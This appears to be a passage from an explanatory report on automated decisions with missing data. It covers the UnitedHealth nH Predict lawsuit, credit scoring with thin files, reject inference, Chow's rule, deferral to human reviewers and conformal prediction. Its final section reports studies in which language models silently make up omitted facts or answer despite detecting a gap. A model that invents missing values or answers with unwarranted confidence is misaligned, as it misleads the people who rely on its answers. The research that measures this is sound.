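The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a slower process that involves more people. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealth, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care after that, until he died.

His estate and other patients or their families brought the case in November 2023. It centers on nH Predict, a model that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses in managing stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients receive daily nursing or rehabilitation after leaving the hospital. Potter reports that the model compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

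The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this prediction in place of a doctor's judgment to end coverage. UnitedHealth denies it. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps patients and care teams plan. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews the patient's clinical information individually and decides.

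UnitedHealth supports this account with declarations by two witnesses. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, about 1,500 of whom work on continued stays, and about 122 medical directors, who get eight to twelve weeks of training. These figures show that the company employs reviewers, but not how many cases each doctor decides or how long a decision takes, which would be more informative.

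Even if a doctor makes every denial, the model can influence which cases reach the doctor. In a hypothetical case, nH Predict projects a 16-day stay for the patient with the broken hip. On day 15, the coordinator can approve more time or refer the case to a doctor. If she treats the projection as the normal length of stay, she will refer more patients as they reach it, and some will lose coverage that she would otherwise have extended herself. The court has not established that coordinators work this way.

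According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, internal documents obtained by the news organization STAT show that managers wanted clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Potter adds that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as "a guide".

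On a projected stay of 16 days, 1% is less than four hours. If the target applied to each patient, coordinators would have had almost no room to depart from the model. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, they could have let one patient stay longer when another left early. Either way, the target would have rewarded coordinators for agreeing with the prediction even when it was wrong, and showing them an explanation could have done little to offset that incentive.

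### What the court has decided so far

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors. A judge allowed part of the case against UnitedHealth to proceed in February 2025, as reported in Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the question is whether the company kept that promise.

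The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, issued in March 2026, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board, projections of cost savings, and records on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. It doesn't have to produce the model's data, rules or source code.

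That choice makes sense for a dispute about human review, because pay and discipline records might show what happens to a coordinator who approves 20 days when nH Predict estimates 16. The source code would show only how nH Predict arrives at 16.

The order also refers to an October 2024 report by staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor with new staff and procedures at the same time as the model, and any of these could have caused the increase. A higher denial rate also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong. NaviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute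 care hospitals, so comparing denial rates there with those in nursing facilities might help separate the model's effect from the contractor's. The plaintiffs had not shown that UnitedHealth's policies for those other facilities were relevant, so the judge did not order the company to produce them.

UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of coordinators and medical directors had been involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. Only about 122 medical directors work for naviHealth now, so most of those people were presumably coordinators. The company's claim that only doctors deny coverage could still be true, but the denial appears to be the last step in a process with many participants.

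A trial may reveal less about wrong denials than the publicity suggests. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the claims review they had been promised. On that theory, even a member whose denial was medically correct may have overpaid. The plaintiffs also propose other ways to calculate damages, based on the alleged breaches of contract.

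The case is still pending. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Some of those dates may have changed. According to the same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), a judge on September 1 extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. The judge also let UnitedHealth add a defense based on a doctrine that can bar customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

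### Why 90% of appeals is not 90% of denials

Many news stories and social media posts say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces the number to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

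The same problem affects the figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, though less severely. Potter reports that these insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Carroll cites figures showing that patients appealed 11.7% of denials and that insurers reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed. At those rates, insurers reversed about 306,000 denials, and patients never appealed about 2.8 million.

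Suppose, generously, that an appeal always gives the right answer. If s is the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those that insurers reverse, and u the unknown share of wrong denials among the rest, the error rate of all denials is:

error rate = s × r + (1 − s) × u

The table shows how much the result depends on u:

| Wrong denials among those never appealed (u) | All denials wrong, Medicare Advantage in 2023 | All denials wrong, UnitedHealth as alleged |
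|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 100% | 98% | 99.98% |

The UnitedHealth appeals are consistent with almost any true error rate. The rate could be 90% only if the patients who never appealed had cases about as strong as those who did. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though a 91-year-old who has just broken a leg may be too ill to appeal even a very bad decision.

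The outcome of an appeal isn't always right, either. Even without new documents, an insurer may reverse a denial because a dispute would cost more than a few days of care. Some of the denials it upholds may be wrong.

It is also unclear whose errors the 90% would measure. UnitedHealth says a physician individually reviews every possible denial. If so, physicians made the denials that were later reversed, and a high error rate would count against the human review as much as the model. If the model replaced the physicians, as the plaintiffs allege, the error rate would count mainly against the model, and against the company for relying on it. The reversal rate can't establish which happened, because it doesn't include what nH Predict projected for each patient or whether a physician looked at the projection.

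A better method is to take a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, and have independent doctors review the files. In a 2022 study of this kind, the inspector general of the US health department examined 250 prior authorization denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied to the 3.2 million denials in 2023, about 416,000 would have been wrong.

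The 13% figure is not evidence about nH Predict, because naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth only the following month. It also covers only denials, so it can't show how often insurers approved care they should have refused. To measure the reviewers' performance, an auditor would need a sample of approvals as well as denials, with the model's output for each case. The auditor could then count how many of the model's wrong recommendations the reviewers corrected and how many right ones they overturned.

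## Why some cases lack the data for a decision

The electrician's 14% default risk could come from a complete file or one with several blanks, and the loan officer couldn't tell which from the number alone. Whether she can do anything about a gap depends on what kind it is.

### Five kinds of gap

| What is wrong | Example | Can the applicant fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| A document is missing | The clinic asks for 14 more days but doesn't attach the hospital's letter | Yes, by having it sent |
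| The record is thin or absent | A nurse who moved to the country last year has no repayment history there | Partly |
| The relevant fact has no field on the form | The electrician's main client is the firm that used to employ her | Only if someone will read it |
| The sources conflict | A tax return shows €38,000 of income, but bank deposits come to €29,000 | Sometimes, by explaining the difference |
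| The case is unlike those the model learned from | A bank that has lent mostly to existing customers gets an application from a new one | No |

More data from the applicant can help when the credit record is thin. Bauer and colleagues think that newer data sources could make credit available to recent immigrants and refugees, who lack the usual signals of creditworthiness. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses that uses their bank statements. But an applicant who has been making repayments for only one year cannot supply a longer history.

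When the form has no field for a fact, the applicant has often supplied it already, as in the German cases of parental leave and severance pay. Adding a field helps only with common facts. When Chander and Srinivasan asked online workers for reasons to deny a loan, they got 60 distinct ones, some of which came up only once. The workers weren't loan officers, but a lender would face the same difficulty with rare reasons. Even with a field for every rare circumstance, there would be too few examples for a model to learn what each one means for repayment.

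If two sources conflict, another document may only add a third figure that matches neither. Someone has to find out why the sources disagree. For example, an applicant's deposits may fall short of their declared income because they have a second account.

An unfamiliar case can lack the data for a decision even when its file is complete and accurate. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) describes a German bank that accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers but only 6.5% of those from new ones. A model trained on the bank's loans would have learned from about 250 new customers. Even if the next new customer sent every document the bank asked for, the model would have little data on people like her.

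### What the model does with a blank

A lender can waste a lot of information by leaving out of its model every input that is sometimes missing. The clearest figures come from medicine. *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), by Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai, describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in the hospital. Its predictions were off by an average of 4.1 days when it used only the inputs that were never missing, and by 2.1 days when the researchers filled the gaps with estimates based on the patient's other data.

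A common way to handle missing data is to fill in a typical value. The software may use the average for everyone, the average for similar people, or a separate prediction for each blank.

Another way to handle missing data is to add a missing-value flag, an extra input that records whether the information was there. A scorecard can do the same by putting blanks in their own category. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) does this for missing monthly income in an example built on data from 150,000 borrowers.

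Some models made of decision trees, such as XGBoost, need neither. At each branching point, training sets a default branch for cases with no value. If the tree splits applicants at an income of €2,500, it might send everyone with a blank to the low-income side because that gave the best predictions on past loans. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can fail if the pattern of blanks changes. For example, if a bank makes the income field optional in its app, many applicants with good incomes will skip it, and the model will still send them to the low-income side.

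### How a guess becomes a reason

In an invented example, a self-employed translator applies to the electrician's bank and leaves her monthly income blank. The average applicant has an 8% risk of default, and the translator's high card use adds 4 percentage points. The model also adds half a point for every €100 of monthly income below the €2,800 average and subtracts half a point for every €100 above it. Past applicants who left the field blank were 3 points riskier than average.

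| How the software treats the blank | Share shown for income | Score | What the bank's system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the average for all applicants, €2,800 | 0 | 12% | Refers her |
| Fills in the average for the self-employed, €2,000 | +4 | 16% | Recommends denial |
| Uses the category "not stated" | +3 | 15% | Recommends denial |
| Has her true income, €3,400 | −3 | 9% | Refers her |

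In the second row, the loan officer would see "Low income: adds 4 points", and the denial notice might say "Income too low". But the translator never stated her income, which is above average. SHAP takes the inputs as given, so its explanation accurately reflects the model's calculation but misrepresents the translator's income.

The first row is harder to notice because income has a share of zero. It probably won't appear on the officer's screen, so nothing will prompt her to ask about it.

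Ahmad and colleagues show a real explanation of this kind for a predicted hospital stay. The third most important reason was an albumin level of 2.4, but the patient never had that blood test. They worry that a doctor who notices this will stop trusting the tool, and that one who doesn't may assume a test has ruled something out. An insurer's doctor deciding whether to approve a longer stay in a rehabilitation clinic could easily face the same problem, because she also reads a prediction next to a list of clinical facts.

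The method used to fill gaps in the data changes the explanation as well as the score. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) compares SHAP values from complete data with those from the same data with 20% to 80% of the entries missing. The effect of each method varied from one dataset to another, so a lender can't rely on a general ranking of methods. Letting XGBoost send missing entries down its default branches usually gave the SHAP values furthest from the originals. Those explanations may still be faithful, because a model trained on data with gaps may work differently from one trained on complete data.

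*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) covers data from several sites, some of which lack whole groups of inputs, as might happen if a bank's branches used different forms. Filling the gaps before calculating Shapley values produced squared errors up to 3.1 times as large as those of methods that leave the gaps empty. The researchers were proposing such a method.

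### When absence counts against the applicant

In the translator's third row, the blank itself adds 3 points. This may improve predictions, because blanks can be informative. Ahmad and colleagues got an average error of only 2.5 days when they replaced test results with a flag for whether the result existed. A doctor usually orders a test because she suspects a problem, so the model can learn from the order even without the result.

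The category "not stated" includes both applicants who are hiding a low income and applicants whose income didn't fit the form, and the model has to treat them alike. A loan officer can tell them apart by asking. If the model's explanation reads "Income not stated: adds 3 points", she can at least see what to ask about, but she would have no reason to ask if it read "Low income: adds 4 points".

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a short credit history in itself lowers a person's score, and one or two small problems, such as a late payment years ago, can do outsized damage because there is so little else in the file.

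### How many people have thin files

About one in eight US adults had no usable credit record in December 2020. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, estimate that 7.0 million adults, or 2.7%, had no record. Another 9.8% had a record that a common commercial model could not score. This group included 5.9% of adults whose record was stale, with no recent activity, and 3.9% whose record held too little information. Other models might be able to score some of these people.

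The update also corrects the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) estimate, still often cited, that 26 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The right number was about 13.5 million. The old data had left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection. The correction moved most of them from "no record" to "record without a score", so the share of adults without a score in 2010 hardly changed, from 19.3% to 18.4%. The difference between the two groups matters to lenders because a file that contains only a debt in collection looks worse than an empty one.

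The CFPB reported in 2015 that about 28% of Black and 27% of Hispanic consumers had no credit score, compared with 16% of White consumers. The bureau has since corrected the data behind those figures, but its update does not include a new breakdown by race.

### Noisier scores for minority and low-income applicants

Even applicants who have a credit score may not have a reliable one. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records of 50 million people to study US mortgage applicants. They measured how well a common credit score ranked people who later defaulted above those who didn't. By this measure, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes.

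Blattner and Nelson also built a model of mortgage lending in which a score equals the applicant's true risk plus random noise. In that model, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants.

Noise can keep good applicants from getting a loan even if the scores are right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines the score with the average risk of the applicant's group, and gives the score less weight when it is noisy. Suppose the group's average risk is 12% and two applicants have scores that imply a risk of 5%. If the lender gives the first score a weight of 80%, its estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4%, and the electrician's bank would approve the loan automatically. If it gives the second a weight of only 40%, the estimate is 9.2%, and the bank would refer the application, even though the second applicant may be just as safe as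 the first.

Better models hardly changed the gap in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models, including machine learning models, on up to 219 facts from the credit records. They also tried a separate model for each group, and they gave minority and low-income applicants more weight in the training data.

The contents of the files explained about half of the gap in accuracy (46% to 53%). Scores were less accurate for people with few accounts, a past default or only one kind of loan, and disadvantaged applicants more often had such files. For people with one or two accounts, the score ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 72% of the time, compared with 85% for people with 10 to 14 accounts. The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people with less stable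 incomes. Adding data on payday loans did not help.

They estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. That estimate depends on their model of the mortgage market, but the measured gap in accuracy does not. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and errors in that inference would be more likely to hide a difference than create one.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

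Lenders never learn whether denied applicants would have repaid, so every model trained on past loans is missing those outcomes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome of a past case.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Fighting Sampling Bias* using rare data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including to people it would normally have denied. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Collecting the data was expensive, because the random loans produced about 530 more bad debts than the same number of normal loans would have.

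If a lender tests a model only on people it approved, the model can look much better than it is. In Kozodoi and colleagues' data, the ranking accuracy measured this way was off by about 12 percentage points.

Reject inference means guessing whether denied applicants would have repaid and adding the guesses to the training data, or correcting in some other way for those applicants' absence from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with nine such methods and tested them on the random loans. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approved the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

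| What the lender does about denied applicants | Ranks a defaulter as riskier | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as defaulters | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Predicts their outcomes with the existing model | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Guesses outcomes only for selected cases | 81.7% | 22.1% |

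Kozodoi and colleagues developed the method in the last row. It skips denied applicants who are very different from anyone the lender approved, and labels only those whose outcomes it can predict with high confidence. It would prevent about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Most of the other methods did worse than ignoring the denied applicants, or only a little better. Without the random loans, nobody could have known which methods helped.

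*AI-BAAM* shows how easily a check on a lender's rejections can become circular. It applies a model trained on approved businesses to the rejected ones, finds that none scores as low-risk, and takes this as a sign that the rejections were justified. But the training data did not include repayment outcomes for rejected businesses, so the result shows only that the model's scores match the lender's decisions.

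An insurer can avoid this circle by having independent doctors review its denials, but no expert can tell from a denied loan application whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Why the guesses rest on untestable assumptions

Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the bank's data. A loan officer talks to all of them and approves 60, of whom 6 default. The bank can't tell from its data how many of the other 40 would have defaulted.

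If her choices had nothing to do with their true risk, the answer is about 4, the same 10% as among the approved. It might be 10 if she is good at spotting risky applicants, or 2 if she was put off by an accent. The bank has the same 60 outcomes in all three cases, so its data can't show which number is right.

Many methods assume that outcomes are what statisticians call "missing at random", meaning that approved and denied applicants with the same recorded data would have defaulted equally often. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this assumption may fail when decisions draw on interviews, documents or other unrecorded soft information. The more information a loan officer has that the model lacks, the more useful her overrides may be, but the less safely the bank can use her decisions to train its next model. Recording her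 reasons would reduce the problem.

Some methods try to avoid the assumption by finding a fact that predicts repayment but did not influence approval. Suppose people who have lived longer at their address repay more often, and the bank ignored this. If approved applicants have lived at their addresses longer than otherwise similar denied ones, the bank must have been picking good payers using other information. The size of the difference shows how strongly it did so.

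Bücker went back to a 2013 study he had co-authored, which covered 9,780 applications to the German bank. The study had used time at the current address in this way because it had almost no influence on approval, but it had almost no power to predict repayment either. The resulting estimate was so imprecise that a good borrower's odds of approval could have been anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those of a bad one with the same recorded data, and that range is itself approximate.

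None of the 13 facts the bank had recorded would have worked. The credit bureau score predicted repayment well enough, but the bank had used it to decide. Bücker also found no usable fact among the six he checked in 1.8 million applications to the US lender Lending Club. He proves that if a lender approves people by a score designed to predict default, any fact that improves the score also affects approval, unless the fact matters in a way the score can't represent. For example, both very low and very high values might be risky, but the score can only rise or fall steadily as the value increases.

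A more modest approach is to ask how wrong the usual assumption could be before a conclusion fails. Bücker let good applicants be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same recorded data. Of nine inputs that had seemed clearly related to repayment among existing customers, only the worst credit bureau class still was. When a loan officer reads a list of reasons, the relationships behind most of them might therefore not hold for the people the bank turned away.

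### Using experts to make up for missing data

An experienced underwriter may know how a rare kind of case tends to turn out even if the training data has few examples. She can contribute this knowledge by writing rules for cases the model gets wrong. In a technique called ripple-down rules, the expert looks at one such case and adds conditions until the rule covers it without changing any answer the model already got right.

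In one test, researchers trained a model on only 500 Lending Club loans, and a credit expert wrote 11 rules to correct it, spending about four minutes on each. On 10,000 new loans, the rules raised the simulated profit by 10.3%, nearly half the 21.5% gain from training the model on 5,000 loans instead.

The result is promising but less impressive than it sounds. With the rules, the lender would have approved 9.1% more good loans and 8.7% more bad ones, so the rules mostly expanded lending at about the same quality. A fair test would have compared the rules with relaxing the model's threshold to approve the same number of extra loans. The researchers also used the model trained on 5,000 loans to choose which errors to show the expert, and a lender short of data wouldn't have that model. The expert knew how each loan had turned out. All the loans had been approved, so the test provides no evidence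 about denied applicants.

The expert's rules used facts already in the file, such as income divided by the monthly payment, so they can help when the model was trained on too few similar cases, but not when a document is missing or the sources conflict. In those cases, a person has to get new information. In the trade-credit experiment described earlier, discretion reduced credit risk only for firms on which the model had almost no data, which suggests that getting new information is worthwhile for such firms.

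Lenders also use expertise less deliberately, when they train models on underwriters' past decisions instead of on repayments. They then don't have to wait for outcomes and can include denied applicants, but the model learns the underwriters' mistakes. Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2024) worked with a specialist lender on this problem in *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting*. Their method combines the evidence about an application, even when it conflicts, and calculates how strongly it supports each possible decision. Comparing this result with the underwriter's decision shows where past decisions were inconsistent. Sachan and colleagues recommend such an audit before a firm spends millions on AI.

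An audit like this is better at finding two underwriters who treat the same kind of applicant differently than at finding a mistake that all of them share. If every underwriter denies applicants on parental leave, their decisions will be consistent, and the firm will have no repayment data from these applicants to check the denials against.

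## When to refer a case with too little data, and what to show the reviewer

When a file contains too little data, a system can approve the application, deny it, ask the customer for more information or refer the case to a person. The standard rule is to compare the costs of these options. This is a good start, but it can't distinguish a case that one more document would settle from a case that will stay uncertain whatever anyone does.

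### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out that a system should decline to decide when the expected loss from its best available decision is greater than the expected loss from declining. For a lender, the loss from declining is the cost of a review.

Suppose a default costs a bank €5,000, refusing someone who would have repaid costs €500, and a review costs €200. (These figures are invented, and this isn't the electrician's bank.) If an applicant's default probability is p, approving costs 5,000 × p on average and denying costs 500 × (1 − p). The bank should refer the application if even the cheaper of the two costs more than a review:

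min(5,000p, 500(1 − p)) > 200

Approving costs more than €200 when p is above 4%, and denying costs more than €200 when p is below 60%. The bank therefore approves below 4%, denies above 60% and refers everyone in between. Without reviewers, it would approve up to about 9%, where the two costs are equal, and deny everyone above that.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the standard rule for declining to decide when both kinds of error carry the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to decide, the system declines whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, a rough estimate is enough, because probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

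A rough risk estimate isn't enough near a threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off. A bank should expect this most with thin files. If an applicant's estimated risk is 3% but her true risk is 12%, the bank approves her automatically and no reviewer sees the file.

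### Two applicants with the same score

Suppose two applicants each have an accurate score of 6%. Approving either has an expected cost of €300, and denying either would cost €470.

The first applicant has a thin file. A bank statement would show whether her risk is 1% (probability 0.8) or 26% (probability 0.2), which average out at 6%. If it is 1%, the bank approves her at an expected cost of €50. If it is 26%, the bank denies her at an expected cost of €370. With the statement, the expected cost falls to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 370 = €114.

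The second applicant has a long, complete record. Six in a hundred people like him default for reasons that no document would reveal, such as an illness next year, so his expected cost stays at €300.

| | Thin file | Complete file |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6% | 6% |
| Expected cost of approving now | €300 | €300 |
| Expected cost after seeing a bank statement | €114 | €300 |
| Most the bank should pay for the statement | €186 | €0 |

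The score alone doesn't distinguish these two applicants. Under Chow's rule the bank refers both, because the expected loss of €300 is more than the €200 cost of a review. But reviewing the second applicant doesn't reduce that loss. For the first, a full review that finds only the bank statement brings the total expected cost to €314, slightly more than approving her at once. The rule fails here because it assumes that a review always leads to the right decision. The bank would do better to send the first applicant an automated request for the statement, which would bring her total to €134 if the request costs €20.

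*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general form of Chow's rule, in which the cost of declining to decide can differ from case to case. This fixes the flaw in principle, since the bank can count the price of the review plus the expected cost of the decision that follows. But the bank then also has to estimate how far the missing information is likely to move the score. It could do this by scoring past applicants with and without their bank statements, although people who sent a statement may differ from people who didn't.

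Missing information is worth requesting only if it could change the decision. If the only possible figures on the statement are 4% and 8%, the bank would approve either way, so requesting it would waste everyone's time.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule ignores how good the reviewer is, but a family of methods called learning to defer takes this into account. The developer trains the system on past cases that include both a person's decision and the outcome, so that the system can estimate whether it or a person is more likely to be right about a new case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that such methods usually model the human expert's performance explicitly.

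Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a simple version to sort wildlife photos by whether they showed an animal. They tried many pairs of thresholds on the model's score and kept the pair that gave the best combined accuracy without referring too many photos. The model alone was right 97.2% of the time and individual people 96.1%. Sending each photo to whichever would classify it correctly would have raised accuracy to 99.4%, because the model and people often made mistakes on different photos.

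For some of these methods, researchers have proved that with enough training data the system approaches the best possible division of work between the model and the person. A bank with a few thousand reviewed files may be far from that division. The proof also assumes that future cases and reviewers resemble past ones. In addition, a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it denied would have repaid their loans.

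The methods also rest on the assumption that people judge equally well whatever cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Much of the Same*. They first showed that three common methods refer rare kinds of case far more often than common ones. When the methods referred about 10% of a set of chest X-rays, they referred 38% to 48% of those showing a rare condition.

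In a study by Pesenti and colleagues, 226 online participants sorted 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". They got 72% of the smooth galaxies right when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. People who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also did worse on those. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect a mix, so after a long run of one answer they switch to the other, often wrongly. A loan officer who has approved twelve referred applications in a row might likewise feel that a denial is due. She knows far more about loans than the participants knew about galaxies, but like them she gets no quick feedback. A bank could at least tell her that referred cases don't come in any particular balance of approvals and denials.

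### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with the set of answers the system can't rule out. Suppose a bank sets aside past loans with known outcomes that it did not use to train the model. For each loan, it looks up the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the model gave a borrower a 14% chance of default, this probability is 14% if he defaulted and 86% if he repaid. Suppose it was below 12% for only 3% of the loans. For each new applicant, the bank then keeps every outcome to which the model gives at least 12%. If the predicted chance of default is 6%, only "repays" is left, and the bank can approve the application. If it is 30%, both outcomes are left, and the bank refers the application.

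The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome for at least 97% of new applicants, after a small correction for the number of past loans. Unlike Chow's rule, this guarantee holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model leaves more applicants with both outcomes in their sets. The main assumption is that new applicants come from the same population as the past loans. That is doubtful in lending, because the bank has outcomes only for people it approved, and a recession can change how borrowers repay.

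The 97% is also an average. If 80 of 1,000 applicants would default, the guarantee allows 30 errors, and all 30 could be defaulters whom the system labels "repays", or three in eight of all defaulters. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for people with thin files. If the bank has enough of them, it can calibrate them as a separate group, and might find that it has to keep every outcome above 4%. The thin-file applicant with a score of 6% would then go to a reviewer, but the bank would still not know that a bank statement could settle her case.

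### What people do when a model abstains

Two experiments, neither on claims or credit, suggest that having had a model affects how a reviewer handles a referred case. None of these methods accounts for that effect.

Bondi and colleagues gave 198 people 80 difficult photos that the model had referred. Each photo came with a note saying the model had referred it, the model's prediction, both or neither. With the note alone, people were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% with neither. The researchers think the note may have made people concentrate harder.

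Showing people the model's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On photos that the model had misjudged, people who saw only the prediction were right just 41.9% of the time. They tended to struggle with the same photos as the model, so they had no firm view of their own to weigh against its prediction. The researchers had picked the photos so that the model was right on exactly half, but even on all referred photos it was right only 57.7% of the time, so its predictions were of little use.

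Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less comfortable result with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read about real patients who were short of breath and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A model gave a score for each condition. For one group, the researchers withheld the wrong scores (and a few right ones) and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the model had a potentially harmful score:

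| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When bad advice was withheld, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they still missed more needed ones. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it was not. Those who had used such tools before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments than without AI, compared with 13 points for the others, but the researchers did not test that difference for significance. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for part of the effect.

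In the wildlife study, the model gave no answer to the only question, whereas in the medical study it gave no score for one condition but scored others, which may have drawn attention to those. An insurance claim often has several criteria too. If the screen rates three criteria for the patient with the broken hip and leaves "second fall" blank, the insurer's doctor may treat the blank as a no, and the patient would go home too early.

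### Whether language models notice what is missing

A system can refer a case for missing data only if it detects that the data is missing. For a scorecard, a line of code can check whether the income field is empty. A language model that reads letters and statements has to detect the gap itself, and tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models often failed to do so.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) combined 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Even the best models struggled with most of them, and larger models did no better. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average, in the same research. It also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which language models made up values for omitted facts, without saying so, 41.1% of the time.

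Some models detect that information is missing but answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on questions that lacked a necessary fact. Before any extra training, the models declined to answer only 21% and 19% of the time, respectively. After ordinary training on such questions, Qwen3 detected the problem in 78% of cases but declined in only 64%, and DeepSeek detected it in 65% and declined in 53%. When models were instead trained to decide first whether a question was answerable, and to stop if it wasn't, they declined in nearly every case where they detected a gap. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a related approach, training a model to answer "I don't know".

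In the closest test to a medical claim, Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Models from the other three providers then judged whether each reply was confident when it should have flagged the gap or asked a question:

| Model | Overconfident replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
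| Grok 4.3 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% |

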